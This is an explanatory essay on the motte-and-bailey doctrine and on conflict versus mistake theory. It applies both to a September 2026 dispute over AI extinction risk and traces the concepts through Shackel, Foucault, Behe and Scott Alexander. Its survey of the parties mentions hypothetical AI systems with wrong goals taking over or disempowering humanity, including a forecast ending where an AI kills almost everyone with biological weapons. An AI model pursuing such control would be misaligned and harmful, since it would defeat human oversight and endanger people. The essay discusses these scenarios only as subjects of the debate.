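# Motte-and-Bailey and Conflict Versus Mistake Theory in Disputes About AI Risk

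## Who disputes AI risk, and over which claims

The terms "motte-and-bailey" and "conflict versus mistake theory" spread through Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, and people on several sides of disputes about AI risk now use them to describe those disputes. Someone commits a motte-and-bailey when they assert a bold, contested claim (the bailey) but defend only a modest one (the motte) when challenged. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel coined the term in 2005. Alexander drew the contrast between conflict and mistake theory in 2018. It concerns whether people disagree because their interests clash or because some of them are wrong.

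Both terms can be applied to a dispute from September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social platform X. He wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, backed Coxon. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. The cognitive scientist Gary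 Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody needed to worry about that particular scenario, but he granted that AI carries "many real risks".

Each side could accuse the other of a motte-and-bailey. Marcus could say that Coxon and Hubinger want the public to believe humanity may be gone in five years, but will defend only a report of their colleagues' beliefs, or a chance of something over one in ten across ten years. Their deadlines also differ, since Coxon's "end of the decade" was three or four years off and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger could say that Marcus wants readers to stop worrying about extinction altogether, but that his headline commits him only to its not happening by 2030, which is compatible with Hubinger's number. Marcus does go further than his headline, writing that he has never seen anyone from that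 world explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every human being. This evidence alone does not establish either charge, because a handful of posts cannot show that one person made the bold claim and then retreated to the modest one when challenged.

The two sides also explain the quarrel differently. Marcus mostly blames error. He thinks people at the AI companies know their technology, but he sees less reason to credit them with broad knowledge of how the rest of the world works. Tyler Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, blames interest. He argues that industry insiders and political groups, with their own motives for keeping AI unregulated, promoted much of the backlash that followed the resignation. His targets are accounts on X and the people who amplify them. Marcus had defended Coxon against false stories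 about Coxon's career. Either side can use either explanation. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, called accusations of this kind "clearly false" and set out evidence against them, as one would for any factual mistake.

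### The parties

AI safety is the research field and movement concerned primarily with catastrophic harm from advanced AI. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) describes its main subject as what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and how to prevent a system with the wrong goals from taking over. Its central term is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some of its members work at nonprofits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), some at universities, and some, like Hubinger, at companies that build the systems they worry about. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, publicly took up the cause in 2023.

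Much of the movement grew out of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who want to reason more accurately and like to state their beliefs as probabilities. It formed in the late 2000s around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, who started the forum LessWrong in 2009. Alexander wrote there before he started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013. He closed it in 2020 and has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten, since 2021. Rationalists often ask an opponent for the crux of a disagreement, meaning a belief that would change the person's conclusion if it changed. The AI safety and rationalist communities overlap heavily, though David Karpf (2026) overstates this in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* when he writes that practically the entire AI safety community is also part of the rationalist one. Hinton and Bengio, for example, came from academic machine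 learning.

Alexander, who popularised the two terms, is himself a party to the dispute. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. Steven Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) cites him as putting the probability that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three.

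AI ethics is the research field and movement concerned mainly with bias, labour, surveillance and concentrated power in AI as companies and governments build and use it now. Häggström adds deepfakes, intellectual property and AI's energy use. Typical cases are hiring software that rates feminine-coded CVs lower and contractors in Kenya doing traumatic work for OpenAI at low pay. Writers often call these concerns "near-term" and those of AI safety "long-term". Häggström wants to drop both labels, since many experts think the decisive moment for AI safety could come this decade. He recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took "AI ethics" and "AI safety" for near-synonyms until 2022, when he discovered that the two communities "despise each other". Much of the quarrel is over attention. Many in AI ethics argue that attention to existential risk takes attention and resources from present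 harms, which this report calls the distraction argument. They made this argument more loudly after a spring 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development.

The AI companies are harder to classify. Anthropic has long presented itself as the safety-minded developer, yet Coxon accused it and OpenAI of caring more about beating each other than about safety. In September 2026 both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Alexander lists three motives that cynics attribute to companies that warn about their own products: to advertise the products' power, to distract from present harms, or to obtain rules that only large firms could satisfy. He answers all three by noting that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was already debating the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is good evidence that Amodei did not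 invent the worry to sell anything, but weaker evidence about what the warnings do for Anthropic now. Marcus objects to the warnings' effects, writing that every time somebody screams that AI will kill us all, investors put in billions more.

Other people want AI development to go faster. Häggström calls accelerationism a third pole, which we need to consider to fully understand the tension between the other two. Some accelerationists expect great benefits, some expect profits, and some fear that China will get ahead. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, quotes the investor Reid Hoffman as saying that the answer to our challenges is to accelerate technology. The essay sorts the disputants into doomsayers, reformers and warriors (who argue from national security and competition) and calls their debate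 "a contest about control and power". This view is very close to conflict theory, but the essay accepts that the doomsayers mean what they say, so it is possible to read a dispute as a struggle over power without accusing anyone of lying.

Sceptics of advanced AI doubt, for different reasons, that machines will become powerful or hostile enough to threaten humanity. Pinker, a psychologist, rejects the idea that intelligence is a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will come eventually, but he doubts that machines will try to take over any time soon, or that they could kill everyone if they did. LeCun says he is not worried. Alexander notes that LeCun runs a $3 billion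 AI company, so anyone who attributes the warnings to financial interest should consider whether it also explains the reassurance. In remarks that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker instead attributed the warnings to error, blaming a "bad epistemic habit" of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious step after another.

### Two ladders of claims

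"AI risk" covers claims of very different strength, and so does scepticism about it. The table lists four of each, from weakest to strongest.

| Claims of danger | Claims against alarm |
|---|---|
| AI could be dangerous | AI is oversold |
| Catastrophe has a non-negligible probability | AI's effects will be slow and manageable |
| Catastrophe is likely | Catastrophic risk is not worth attention |
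| Catastrophe is nearly certain | Catastrophe is impossible |

In what follows, a doom claim is a claim that catastrophe is likely or nearly certain. A dismissal is a claim that catastrophic risk is not real or does not deserve attention. Claiming only that AI is oversold, or that its effects will come slowly, is not a dismissal.

Almost everyone in the dispute accepts that AI could be dangerous. Pinker (2026) calls most of the doomer scenarios "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, but its standfirst says the dangers of AI are real. In the satire *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) has Rand tell Alexander and Pinker they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it.

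The disputes start with probabilities. Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Hubinger's and Alexander's own estimates belong in the same group. The next claim starts at 50%, which is the top of Hinton's range of 10% to 50%. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is also at that threshold, having spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, is well above it. By Alexander's account, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

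MIRI is at the most pessimistic end of the dispute. MIRI's *The Problem* says that the organization's research scientists think the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In support, MIRI quotes a one-sentence 2023 statement, endorsed by many senior researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement gives no probability, so a researcher who thought the chance of extinction was 5% could sign it in good conscience. MIRI quotes the statement accurately, but a reader could easily conclude that all those researchers had endorsed something close to MIRI's view.

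MIRI's claim is also conditional, so even honest people can misunderstand each other's probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 95% chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence this decade, and a 30% chance that they build it by then. The chance of catastrophe by that route is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. The same person can truthfully say that disaster is nearly certain if companies go ahead, and that it is less likely than not overall. An opponent who hears the first statement and later the second will suspect a retreat, even though the person's view hasn't changed. Deadlines cause the same confusion, as with Coxon and Hubinger.

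Of the sceptics' claims, the claim that AI is oversold has held up worst, at least as a claim about what the systems can do. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) quotes Pinker doubting in 2023 that the technology would "improve exponentially". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a well-known open question about the equations of fluid motion. The roboticist Rodney Brooks defends the next claim, that AI's effects will be manageable. He holds that we will see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. Better models alone do not refute that claim, because it is about pace.

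The journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* that catastrophic risk is not worth attention. He calls the press's obsession with doomsday a misdirection that hides something deadlier, the failure of the regulators who should protect the public. A person could make this claim about priorities without quantifying the risk.

Hardly anyone says outright that catastrophe is impossible. Meredith Whittaker, whom Häggström counts among the AI ethicists, came close when she called existential risk from AI "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Pinker's claim is about "most" scenarios, so it doesn't rule out all of them.

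Different people hold these positions. Someone who hears from MIRI, Kokotajlo and Hubinger in the same week may mistake them for one speaker who keeps changing position, and AI safety researchers can make the same mistake about Bode, Brooks and Marcus. Showing that a person has used a motte-and-bailey requires two claims of different strength from that person, and some evidence that they retreated to the weaker one when challenged.

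### Extinction, disempowerment and "doom"

The ladders don't specify what the catastrophe is. It could be extinction, in which no humans remain, or disempowerment, in which humans live on, perhaps in some comfort, but permanently lose control of their future to AI systems. "Doom" is slang for either or both. *Levels of Doom*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the word is also vague about timing, since speakers rarely give a date for checking whether doom has happened.

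The figures above mix these outcomes. Kokotajlo's 80%, as Alexander gives it, is for AI killing everyone. Christiano's 50/50 is for "doom". Survey respondents estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so their answers are not estimates of extinction alone. A researcher who was sure that humans would survive could still have answered 10% because AI might leave them permanently powerless.

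People also disagree about how bad disempowerment would be. *Levels of Doom* observes that many people already feel they have little say over the world and are content enough, so a future under benevolent machines may not sound like doom to them. The post suggests that each side could use a motte-and-bailey here. Someone who fears extinction may argue in terms of existential risk, which is easier to defend because it includes disempowerment. Someone who wants superintelligence for its own sake, whatever happens to humans, may talk about the abundance and stability it would bring.

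The distinction between extinction and loss of control also affects which objections apply. Yudkowsky frames his arguments around extinction, but *Levels of Doom* suggests that many of them would still hold if AI systems cared about humanity just enough to preserve it in some form. Marcus demands an explanation of how machines would kill every last human. That is a fair challenge to someone who predicts extinction, but it has much less force against someone who predicts that humans will survive and no longer be in charge.

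## Motte-and-bailey from 2005 to 2014

Nicholas Shackel coined the term in a philosophical dispute, in his attack on postmodernism, *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). He counted as postmodernists Jean-François Lyotard, Richard Rorty, deconstructivists, some feminist theorists and a school of sociologists of science. He thought they all held that rationality is whatever people make it, and so cannot objectively constrain anyone. He was tired of refuting the same claims each time they reappeared, so he put together a "little museum" of rhetorical manoeuvres and named each one, to build up "a vocabulary of dismissal". The paper is partly a joke, and he hints that he wrote some passages in the spirit of the people he is mocking.

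A motte-and-bailey castle has a stone tower on a mound (the motte) and a stretch of good land around it (the bailey), with a ditch at the edge. People live on the land because the tower is dark and dank. The ditch is enough to hold off a few raiders, but when a larger force comes, people retreat to the tower, wait for the attackers to give up, and move back out. In the analogy, the bailey is a position that its supporters want but cannot defend well, and the motte is a duller, defensible position that they do not want. People who use the term now often forget that the motte has to be unwanted. A modest claim isn't a motte if the person making it would be content for everyone to accept it and go no further.

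The doctrine is one of five manoeuvres in the paper. The simplest is the Troll's Truism, an ambiguous sentence that is trivial on one reading and exciting but false on another. Shackel's example is that anything constructed could be constructed differently, which is trivial if it refers to our beliefs but startling if it refers to the world. An Equivocating Fulcrum is a key word with two meanings that can support any number of bad arguments. Lyotard's "legitimation", for instance, covers both showing that science produces knowledge and showing that knowledge is worth having, so a failure to show the second looks like a failure to show the first. The Postmodernist Fox-trot is the practice of relying on standards of reasoning while denying that one holds any position on them, which leaves a critic nothing to refute. A discipline becomes a Rankly Relativising Field when enough of its members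 work this way.

Shackel's example of an actual retreat comes from the Sokal affair. In 1996 a cultural studies journal published a hoax article by the physicist Alan Sokal, which mocked the idea of an external world with properties independent of humanity. The literary theorist Stanley Fish replied that of course the world is real, and that only the vocabularies we use to describe it are social constructs. Shackel reads this as a retreat to the trivial truth. It could also be a correction, since the bold claim was in Sokal's parody and Shackel quotes no earlier passage where Fish made it.

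### Foucault on truth

Shackel works through one example at length. In "Truth and Power", Michel Foucault says that truth "is already power", and that the political question is truth itself, not error or ideology. This is the bailey, and it sounds as though what is true depends on who is in charge.

Foucault also says that we should understand truth as "a system of ordered procedures" for producing and circulating statements. Shackel calls this Humpty Dumptying, after the Lewis Carroll character who makes words mean whatever he chooses. Shackel replaces "truth" with its definition in the exciting passage, which leaves remarks about how institutions produce statements and how politics and money affect them. Hardly anyone would deny those remarks, so they are the motte.

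One could object that Foucault is offering a theory of what truth is, rather than redefining a word. Shackel answers by shortening the theory to "a belief is true if and only if society manufactures it". He then borrows a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. Any adequate theory of truth must imply every sentence of the form "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white". To avoid complications of tense, Shackel pretends that it is the year 0, and argues roughly as follows:

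1. "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if society manufactures that belief. (Foucault's theory)
2. Society does manufacture that belief.
3. So "The sun revolves around the earth" is true.
4. "The sun revolves around the earth" is true if and only if the sun revolves around the earth. (Tarski's condition)
5. So the sun revolves around the earth.

The conclusion is false, so the theory must be false too. Foucault can have a false theory of truth or a true account of something else, and Shackel thinks Foucault seems profound because he appears to offer both. Shackel labels fourteen words and phrases in one passage by the sense they carry. Eight have only the redefined sense, three have only the ordinary one, and three have both.

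The argument succeeds against the theory, if Foucault held it. It is harder to show that he was equivocating. His bold statements and his definition are within three pages of each other, and at one point he says that by "truth" he does not mean the truths that people discover and accept. Shackel calls this poor craftsmanship that exposes the trick, but a defender could say that Foucault was defining his term. When several people did defend Foucault, Shackel replied in 2014 that the redefinition leaves no reason to use the word "truth" at all, and that Foucault wants readers to think he has undermined their ordinary beliefs about truth. Shackel may well be right, but this is a claim about Foucault's purposes, and the 2005 paper shows only that Foucault could retreat to his definition if challenged, without quoting any occasion when he did.

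### Other names, and immunizing strategies

*Here be Dragons* (Boudry, 2011), a thesis largely about pseudoscience, cites the philosopher André Kukla, who had named two forms of the move in 2000, the "switcheroo" and the "reverse switcheroo". In a switcheroo, someone argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and then carries on as if they had established a strong one. In the reverse, they assert the strong version, run into trouble, and pretend they only ever meant the weak one. Kukla noted that a person can "maintain an indefensible position forever" by alternating the two.

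In 2007 John Holbo complained on the blog Crooked Timber that the move still had no accepted name, and he proposed "the two-step of terrific triviality". He was criticising the conservative columnist Jonah Goldberg, who had faulted both liberals and conservatives for taking too little account of culture. Goldberg then explained that he meant only that "government isn't everything", which, as Holbo says, nobody would dispute.

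Boudry puts the move in a wider class of defenses that protect a belief system from criticism or evidence. An immunizing strategy, in his sense, is an argument that people bring in from outside the system, while an epistemic defense mechanism is part of the system's own structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* likewise notes that this kind of manoeuvre makes pseudoscience impervious to counterarguments.

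Boudry's best example is Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design. Behe calls a biological system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any one part is removed. He argues that such a system could not have evolved by natural selection, because any precursor that lacked a part would not have functioned. Biologists answer that evolution often takes indirect routes and reuses parts that previously did something else. According to Boudry, Behe then retreats to saying that some systems break down when they lose a part, but later goes back to treating irreducible complexity as a major problem for evolution. This is a better example than Foucault because the same person makes both claims and switches back and forth between them.

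Boudry also discusses the Jehovah's Witnesses, who decided after 1874 that Christ had returned on schedule, but invisibly. They weakened their prediction, but this isn't quite a motte-and-bailey, because they could hardly go back to claiming that everyone had seen him.

### A doctrine, not a fallacy

By September 2014 bloggers were applying the term to ethics, politics and religion. Shackel was impressed by how they used it, but he wrote a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog to correct those who called the motte-and-bailey a fallacy or a form of equivocation. A fallacy is an invalid argument, and equivocation is changing the meaning of a term that ought to stay fixed. A doctrine is a body of propositions, so it can't be either. People can use a motte-and-bailey doctrine to commit fallacies, the crudest of which is "Motte, therefore Bailey".

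The distinction between a doctrine and a fallacy affects who is open to criticism. Some of the accused had replied that the charge was unfair because different people advanced the motte and the bailey. Shackel agrees that this would be a good reply to a charge of fallacy, since a critic would need to identify a single argument. But he thinks anyone who declares adherence to the doctrine can be criticised for it. His concern is with "true believers" who advance the bailey while others protect them by defending the motte.

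Shackel's step of criticizing those others matters mainly for people who have avoided saying whether they accept the bailey. If they accept it, a critic can ask them to defend it without mentioning the motte-and-bailey, and if they reject it, they don't adhere to the doctrine, whatever they call themselves. Even when they have avoided saying, the critic is claiming that the bailey survives because these people defend the motte. That causal claim needs evidence, such as believers in the bailey who cite the motte's defenders when challenged.

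A movement most clearly shares a doctrine when its members have endorsed a platform or founding text that contains both the motte and the bailey. A common label is much weaker evidence. In his original paper, Shackel concludes that postmodernism as a whole is a motte-and-bailey doctrine, though he admits that he had no time to defend "that rather large claim" in detail. His conclusion is open to the objection that postmodernists may share only a label, since Foucault and Rorty, for example, signed no joint manifesto.

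Several later posts on LessWrong discuss what goes wrong when critics skip this step. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* describes three hypothetical groups. Group A always makes a sensible claim, group B always makes a crazy one, and group C makes the crazy claim but retreats to the sensible one when challenged. If someone from group A says they never believed the crazy claim, a critic can reply that this is just the motte and produce real quotations from group C. Every sensible thing group A says then counts as further evidence against it, so group A cannot disprove the accusation.

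An argument can look like a motte-and-bailey even if nobody is in group C. *Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* describes an online argument among twelve people who formed their opinions more or less independently. Some defend a bailey, some a motte, and some slight variants of each. None of them has changed position, but together they can look like one shifting opponent, just as MIRI, Kokotajlo and Hubinger can. In *Mob and Bailey*, a LessWrong writer called Screwtape presents a conversation in which Bob seems to alternate between courtesy and abuse, then reprints it with the names corrected to show that the abuse came from someone called Bella. Screwtape advises picking one person, asking what they believe, and ignoring everyone else until that conversation is over.

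This is good advice for anyone who wants to change minds, but it could excuse organised groups too easily. *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* gives the example of Finnish political parties, whose youth organisations often make more radical claims than the parties do. This is probably partly deliberate and partly because young people are more radical. It is impossible to tell how much each reason contributes, which helps a party that wants deniability.

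A commenter on the same post suggests, as a practical check, asking the reasonable person to say in their own group's forum that the bailey is false. If they disown it privately but won't do so publicly, and then share the next post that asserts it, suspicion is fair. I would put less weight on silence alone, because nobody has time to disown every foolish person who shares their label. Another commenter points out that if you answer every such demand, strangers can take up your time by threatening your reputation.

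### Alexander's restatement

Alexander felt he had explained the term badly before, and tried again on 3 November 2014 with *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*. In his version, the person who retreats claims to have meant the modest statement all along, then goes back to the bold one when the argument is over. This leaves out most of Shackel's philosophy and focuses on the sequence of events, which makes an accusation of motte-and-bailey easier to check. Alexander linked to Shackel's correction but still called motte-and-bailey a fallacy.

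Most of Alexander's examples are about other people, such as believers who define God as the order and beauty of the universe only when atheists challenge them. Two are about his own side. In the first, critics complain that rationalists present Bayesian statistics and utilitarianism as simply what being rational means. If anyone questions this, the rationalists answer that they only meant doing what works, given a person's own aims. The second is an early application of the term to beliefs about AI. Alexander writes that "singularitarians" predict a technological singularity with certainty, on the grounds that the word only means a time when technology is too different to imagine. The rest of the time, they use it to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. He says this scenario is far less certain and needs much more evidence.

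Proving the motte gives the bailey little support if the motte was already nearly certain. Call the bailey B and the motte M, and suppose that B entails M, as an intelligence explosion would presumably entail very strange technology. Then the probability of B given M is P(B)/P(M). If someone starts with P(M) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.10, conclusive proof of the motte should raise their probability for the bailey only to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If they had started with P(M) = 0.50, the same proof would have doubled it to 0.20, so evidence for a modest claim can matter a great deal when people doubted that claim. If the bailey doesn't entail the motte, as when a speaker has redefined a word, proving the motte may not support the bailey at all.

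Alexander credits a friend with noticing that the motte-and-bailey is the mirror image of the weak man. Someone using a weak man attacks a real but unrepresentatively poor version of a position as if it stood for the whole. Alexander's example is a critic who argues against religion by attacking believers who want to kill gay people. Such believers exist, but they are a poor guide to what the Pope thinks. The critic has replaced a strong position with a weak one that is easier to attack. Someone using a motte-and-bailey does the reverse, replacing a weak position with a strong one that is easier to defend.

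With the same numbers, refuting the bailey lowers the probability of the motte only from 0.95 to (0.95 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.944. Refuting the singularitarians' intelligence explosion therefore does almost nothing to show that technology won't get strange.

In *Defense escalation* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman described people who answer a criticism by exaggerating it and then refuting the exaggeration. He called this a reversed version of the motte-and-bailey. The defender exaggerates the critic's claim instead of changing their own.

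Alexander foresaw that people who knew both terms would shout "You're weak-manning me!" and "No, you're motte-and-baileying me!" at each other. He recommends debating specific propositions instead of clouds of ideas such as "feminism". "Does this treatment cure cancer?" is a better question than "Is quackery okay?" because it is specific enough to make any change of subject obvious. In a dispute about the singularity, the two sides could drop the word and ask whether AI will rapidly improve itself by a given date.

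*Motte/bailey doctrine is often a byproduct of distributed argumentation* objects that this works only with two or three people, since nobody can make a whole forum agree on one proposition. Sometimes the argument is also about a group's reputation, which its members can't just decline to discuss.

### Four conditions for the charge

Putting Shackel's doctrine and Alexander's sequence together gives a test for any particular accusation:

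1. There are two distinct claims, and the accused wants people to accept the bolder one.
2. The same person made both claims, or the people who made them share a doctrine that contains both.
3. Someone challenged the bold claim, and the reply put the modest claim in its place.
4. The bold claim later came back, without any new support.

The list does not include bad faith. One commenter on *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* reports that he had been switching between two models of consciousness without noticing, and adds that shouting "motte and bailey" at someone in that state would only make them defensive. The test can establish that a person moved back and forth, which is usually enough for an argument, but not whether they meant to.

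Behe meets all four conditions, if Boudry describes him correctly. Foucault meets the first two at most, because Shackel documents neither a challenge nor a retreat. Fish's reply to Sokal looks more like a retreat, but Shackel would need to show that Fish shared the doctrine Sokal was parodying. Alexander's singularitarians are only an illustration, since he names and quotes nobody. He also names and quotes nobody when he describes postmodernists defending a culture that thinks the sun is light glinting off the horns of a Sky Ox, and one reader suspected him of having built "a straw Sky Ox".

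The fourth condition separates a motte-and-bailey from honest revision. Someone who overstates a claim, hears a good objection and settles on a weaker claim has done what people should do in an argument. They may even return to the strong claim later if they have a better argument for it. It is suspicious when someone concedes the point and later repeats the original claim as if no one had objected.

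It is harder to judge someone who says different things to different audiences. A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation is safe and tell colleagues that it kills one patient in five thousand. Both statements express the same view at different levels of detail, and the surgeon would willingly make either one with patient and colleagues present. By contrast, a commenter on Shackel's 2014 post describes cranks who tell the public conspiracy theories about vaccines but tell experts that they merely have concerns. A fair check is whether the speaker would repeat the popular version in front of the experts.

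Sometimes the speaker never states the bold version. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a post about later disputes over AI, describes people who make a hedged claim and let others spread it without the hedges. They may welcome the result, but they don't meet the second condition unless they share a doctrine with those who spread the claim. Critics should instead fault them for being careless about how others will repeat their claims.

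### Is the diagnosis "invariably fatal"?

Shackel wrote in 2005 that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" to a philosophical doctrine, and he repeated the sentence in 2014. He argued that once someone makes the diagnosis, people who know the doctrine will see that it survived only through systematic vacillation.

This is too strong. How well a claim holds up in argument depends on who is defending it. Suppose a student says that natural selection produced the human eye. Behe's admirers press her on the intermediate stages, she can't describe them, and she falls back on saying that species change over time. The next day she repeats her original claim. She meets all four conditions, yet she is right about the eye, and a biologist could have defended the bold claim without retreating. The diagnosis shows that she defended the claim badly, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

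Shackel also says that a theory can be a motte-and-bailey doctrine just by having a dull, defensible core surrounded by exciting claims that are harder to defend. That describes most young research fields, including respectable ones. Researchers explore by making conjectures beyond what they can prove, and they aren't always sure which claims they can prove. Writing about immunizing strategies, Boudry similarly concedes that scientists also protect their theories with auxiliary hypotheses, and that there is often no clear point at which this becomes pseudoscience. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, he asks whether the added hypotheses lead to theoretical progress or only save the theory from refutation.

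When a motte-and-bailey charge succeeds, the audience should stop counting evidence for the motte as evidence for the bailey, beyond the half a percentage point or so that it was worth. They should then ask what other evidence there is for the bailey, since its defenders may have some. The same applies to the charges that people later made against doom claims and against dismissals of AI risk.

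## Conflict and mistake theory from 2018 to 2020

A motte-and-bailey charge is about how someone argues, while conflict and mistake theory are about why people disagree. Alexander contrasted the two theories on 24 January 2018 in *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, during a quarrel over public choice theory, which uses economics to study politics and assumes that voters, politicians and officials pursue their own interests. The magazine Jacobite had claimed that socialists never talk about rent-seeking (using political influence to gain wealth without producing any) or the principal-agent problem (how to get someone who acts for you to serve your interests instead of their own). It said socialists expect ideology to solve such problems. An article in The Baffler, a left-wing magazine, had called public choice theory racist. Alexander tried to imagine how a Marxist would answer Jacobite, and decided that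 the two sides were not having the same kind of argument.

He took the idea from a Reddit user, no_bear_so_low (2017), whose *Socialism, communism and marxism pt: 1* tried to explain why communists in a survey about trust looked more like the alt-right than like the mainstream left. Its explanation was that people on the hard left and hard right are more likely to think that political disagreements reflect irreconcilable interests and that politics is full of zero-sum games, in which one side gains only what the other loses. People who believe this tend to become cynical about politics.

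Alexander turned the idea into a pair of caricatures. His mistake theorists think of politics as medicine, in which the state is ill and everyone is a doctor arguing over the diagnosis. They need debate because each knows something the others don't. His conflict theorists think of politics as war between the elites and the people. An employee can "debate" a raise with the boss, but both know that the outcome depends on how much power each has.

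The two types also see their opponents differently. A mistake theorist thinks that people who want higher interest rates and people who want lower ones all want a good economy, and that the only interesting question is who is right. A conflict theorist thinks the most important fact is that the sides are unequal, since the elites have money and the people outnumber them.

Mistake theorists and conflict theorists also disagree about experts. Mistake theorists like surprising results, such as studies which find that raising the minimum wage hurts the poor, and conclude that policy needs more research. Conflict theorists suspect that such results are excuses. In Alexander's parody, an elite "shill" answers every proposal to feed the poor with a PowerPoint presentation proving that it would make the Yellowstone supervolcano erupt. Conflict theorists therefore put their hopes in passion and organisation.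 To a mistake theorist, this is like protesters blockading a hospital until the staff diagnose lupus. Mistake theorists compare limits on free speech to a drug company that owns a hospital and fires doctors for prescribing its competitors' products, while conflict theorists compare open debate to enemy planes dropping leaflets that tell soldiers to surrender.

Sociologists were already using the name "conflict theory" for something else. EBSCO's *Conflict Theory*, a reference article, traces it to Marx and to later theorists such as Ralf Dahrendorf and Randall Collins, who were responding to Talcott Parsons's structural functionalism, which emphasises stability and shared norms. These sociologists ask how societies hold together and change, whereas Alexander asks why people disagree about policy and what to do about it. A sociologist can use evidence in a journal article to argue that class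 struggle drives history, which Alexander's conflict theorist would see little point in doing. Structural functionalism also differs from mistake theory, because someone can explain how a norm keeps a society stable without thinking that anyone has made an error. Many sociologists consider structural functionalism and their own conflict theory complementary.

### Easy and hard versions

Alexander divided each theory into an easy and a hard version. Easy mistake theorists think stupid people make simple errors, such as denying the evidence for global warming. Hard mistake theorists think the questions are difficult and the evidence is incomplete, as with the contradictory studies of the minimum wage. Easy conflict theorists think bad people want evil things. Hard conflict theorists think people have comprehensible worldviews that clash, as when some people want to end poverty by spreading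 modern industrial civilisation and others want to preserve traditional cultures.

Mistake theory is not always more polite than conflict theory. An easy mistake theorist thinks opponents are fools, while a hard conflict theorist may respect them and still expect that no study will change their minds. Hard conflict theory also doesn't require anyone to be selfish or lie.

Alexander described his blog as "Hard Mistake Theory Central", but admitted that he had treated conflict theorists as making an easy mistake. He had assumed they had never learned to interpret their opponents charitably and needed a lesson in elementary philosophy. "This was wrong of me," he wrote. He still thought conflict theory was probably the less helpful way to view the world in general, but now thought he had to argue for that position.

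A later LessWrong post, which prompted a long reply titled *Is utilitarianism the result of a Conflict Theory singularity?*, called people who make this error evangelistic mistake theorists. They think conflict theorists are confused mistake theorists who will change their minds once someone explains mistake theory to them. Object-level mistake theorists think conflict theorists understand mistake theory, have rejected it, and may therefore have something to teach. The evangelistic view sounds friendlier, but its holders have to believe that a huge number of people are ignorant of something quite simple.

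### A mistake theorist's picture

Some critics thought Alexander was still doing this in the post where he apologised for it. The conflict theorists he describes there dream of a revolution in which their side wins "once and for all". Most people who see politics as a clash of interests instead join unions, lobby their councils and vote, and they expect to have to do it again in a few years. Alexander also predicted that conflict theorists would not respond to criticism "by politely explaining why you're incorrect".

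Several of them did that within five days, and Alexander published their comments in *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018). One leftist, aciddc, wrote that both theories were valuable, but that all leftists understand the liberal view, while even very clever liberals can go a long time without considering the leftist one. A Marxist called Ben Wave said he preferred to cooperate with opponents who were willing to cooperate. People who enjoy reading Alexander are not typical conflict theorists, but they are enough to refute a prediction about conflict theorists in general.

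A Tumblr user called unknought raised the more basic objection that Alexander had treated rent-seeking and principal-agent problems as mistake theorists' concepts, even though both are cases where powerful people's goals diverge from the common good. Unknought thought that conflict theory, if it means anything, must be about such cases. Unknought also argued that Alexander's case for free speech depends on a conflict of interest, since a patient who discovers that a drug company controls the hospital should stop trusting its doctors. Alexander accepted both points and conceded that his descriptions had not captured what he had in mind.

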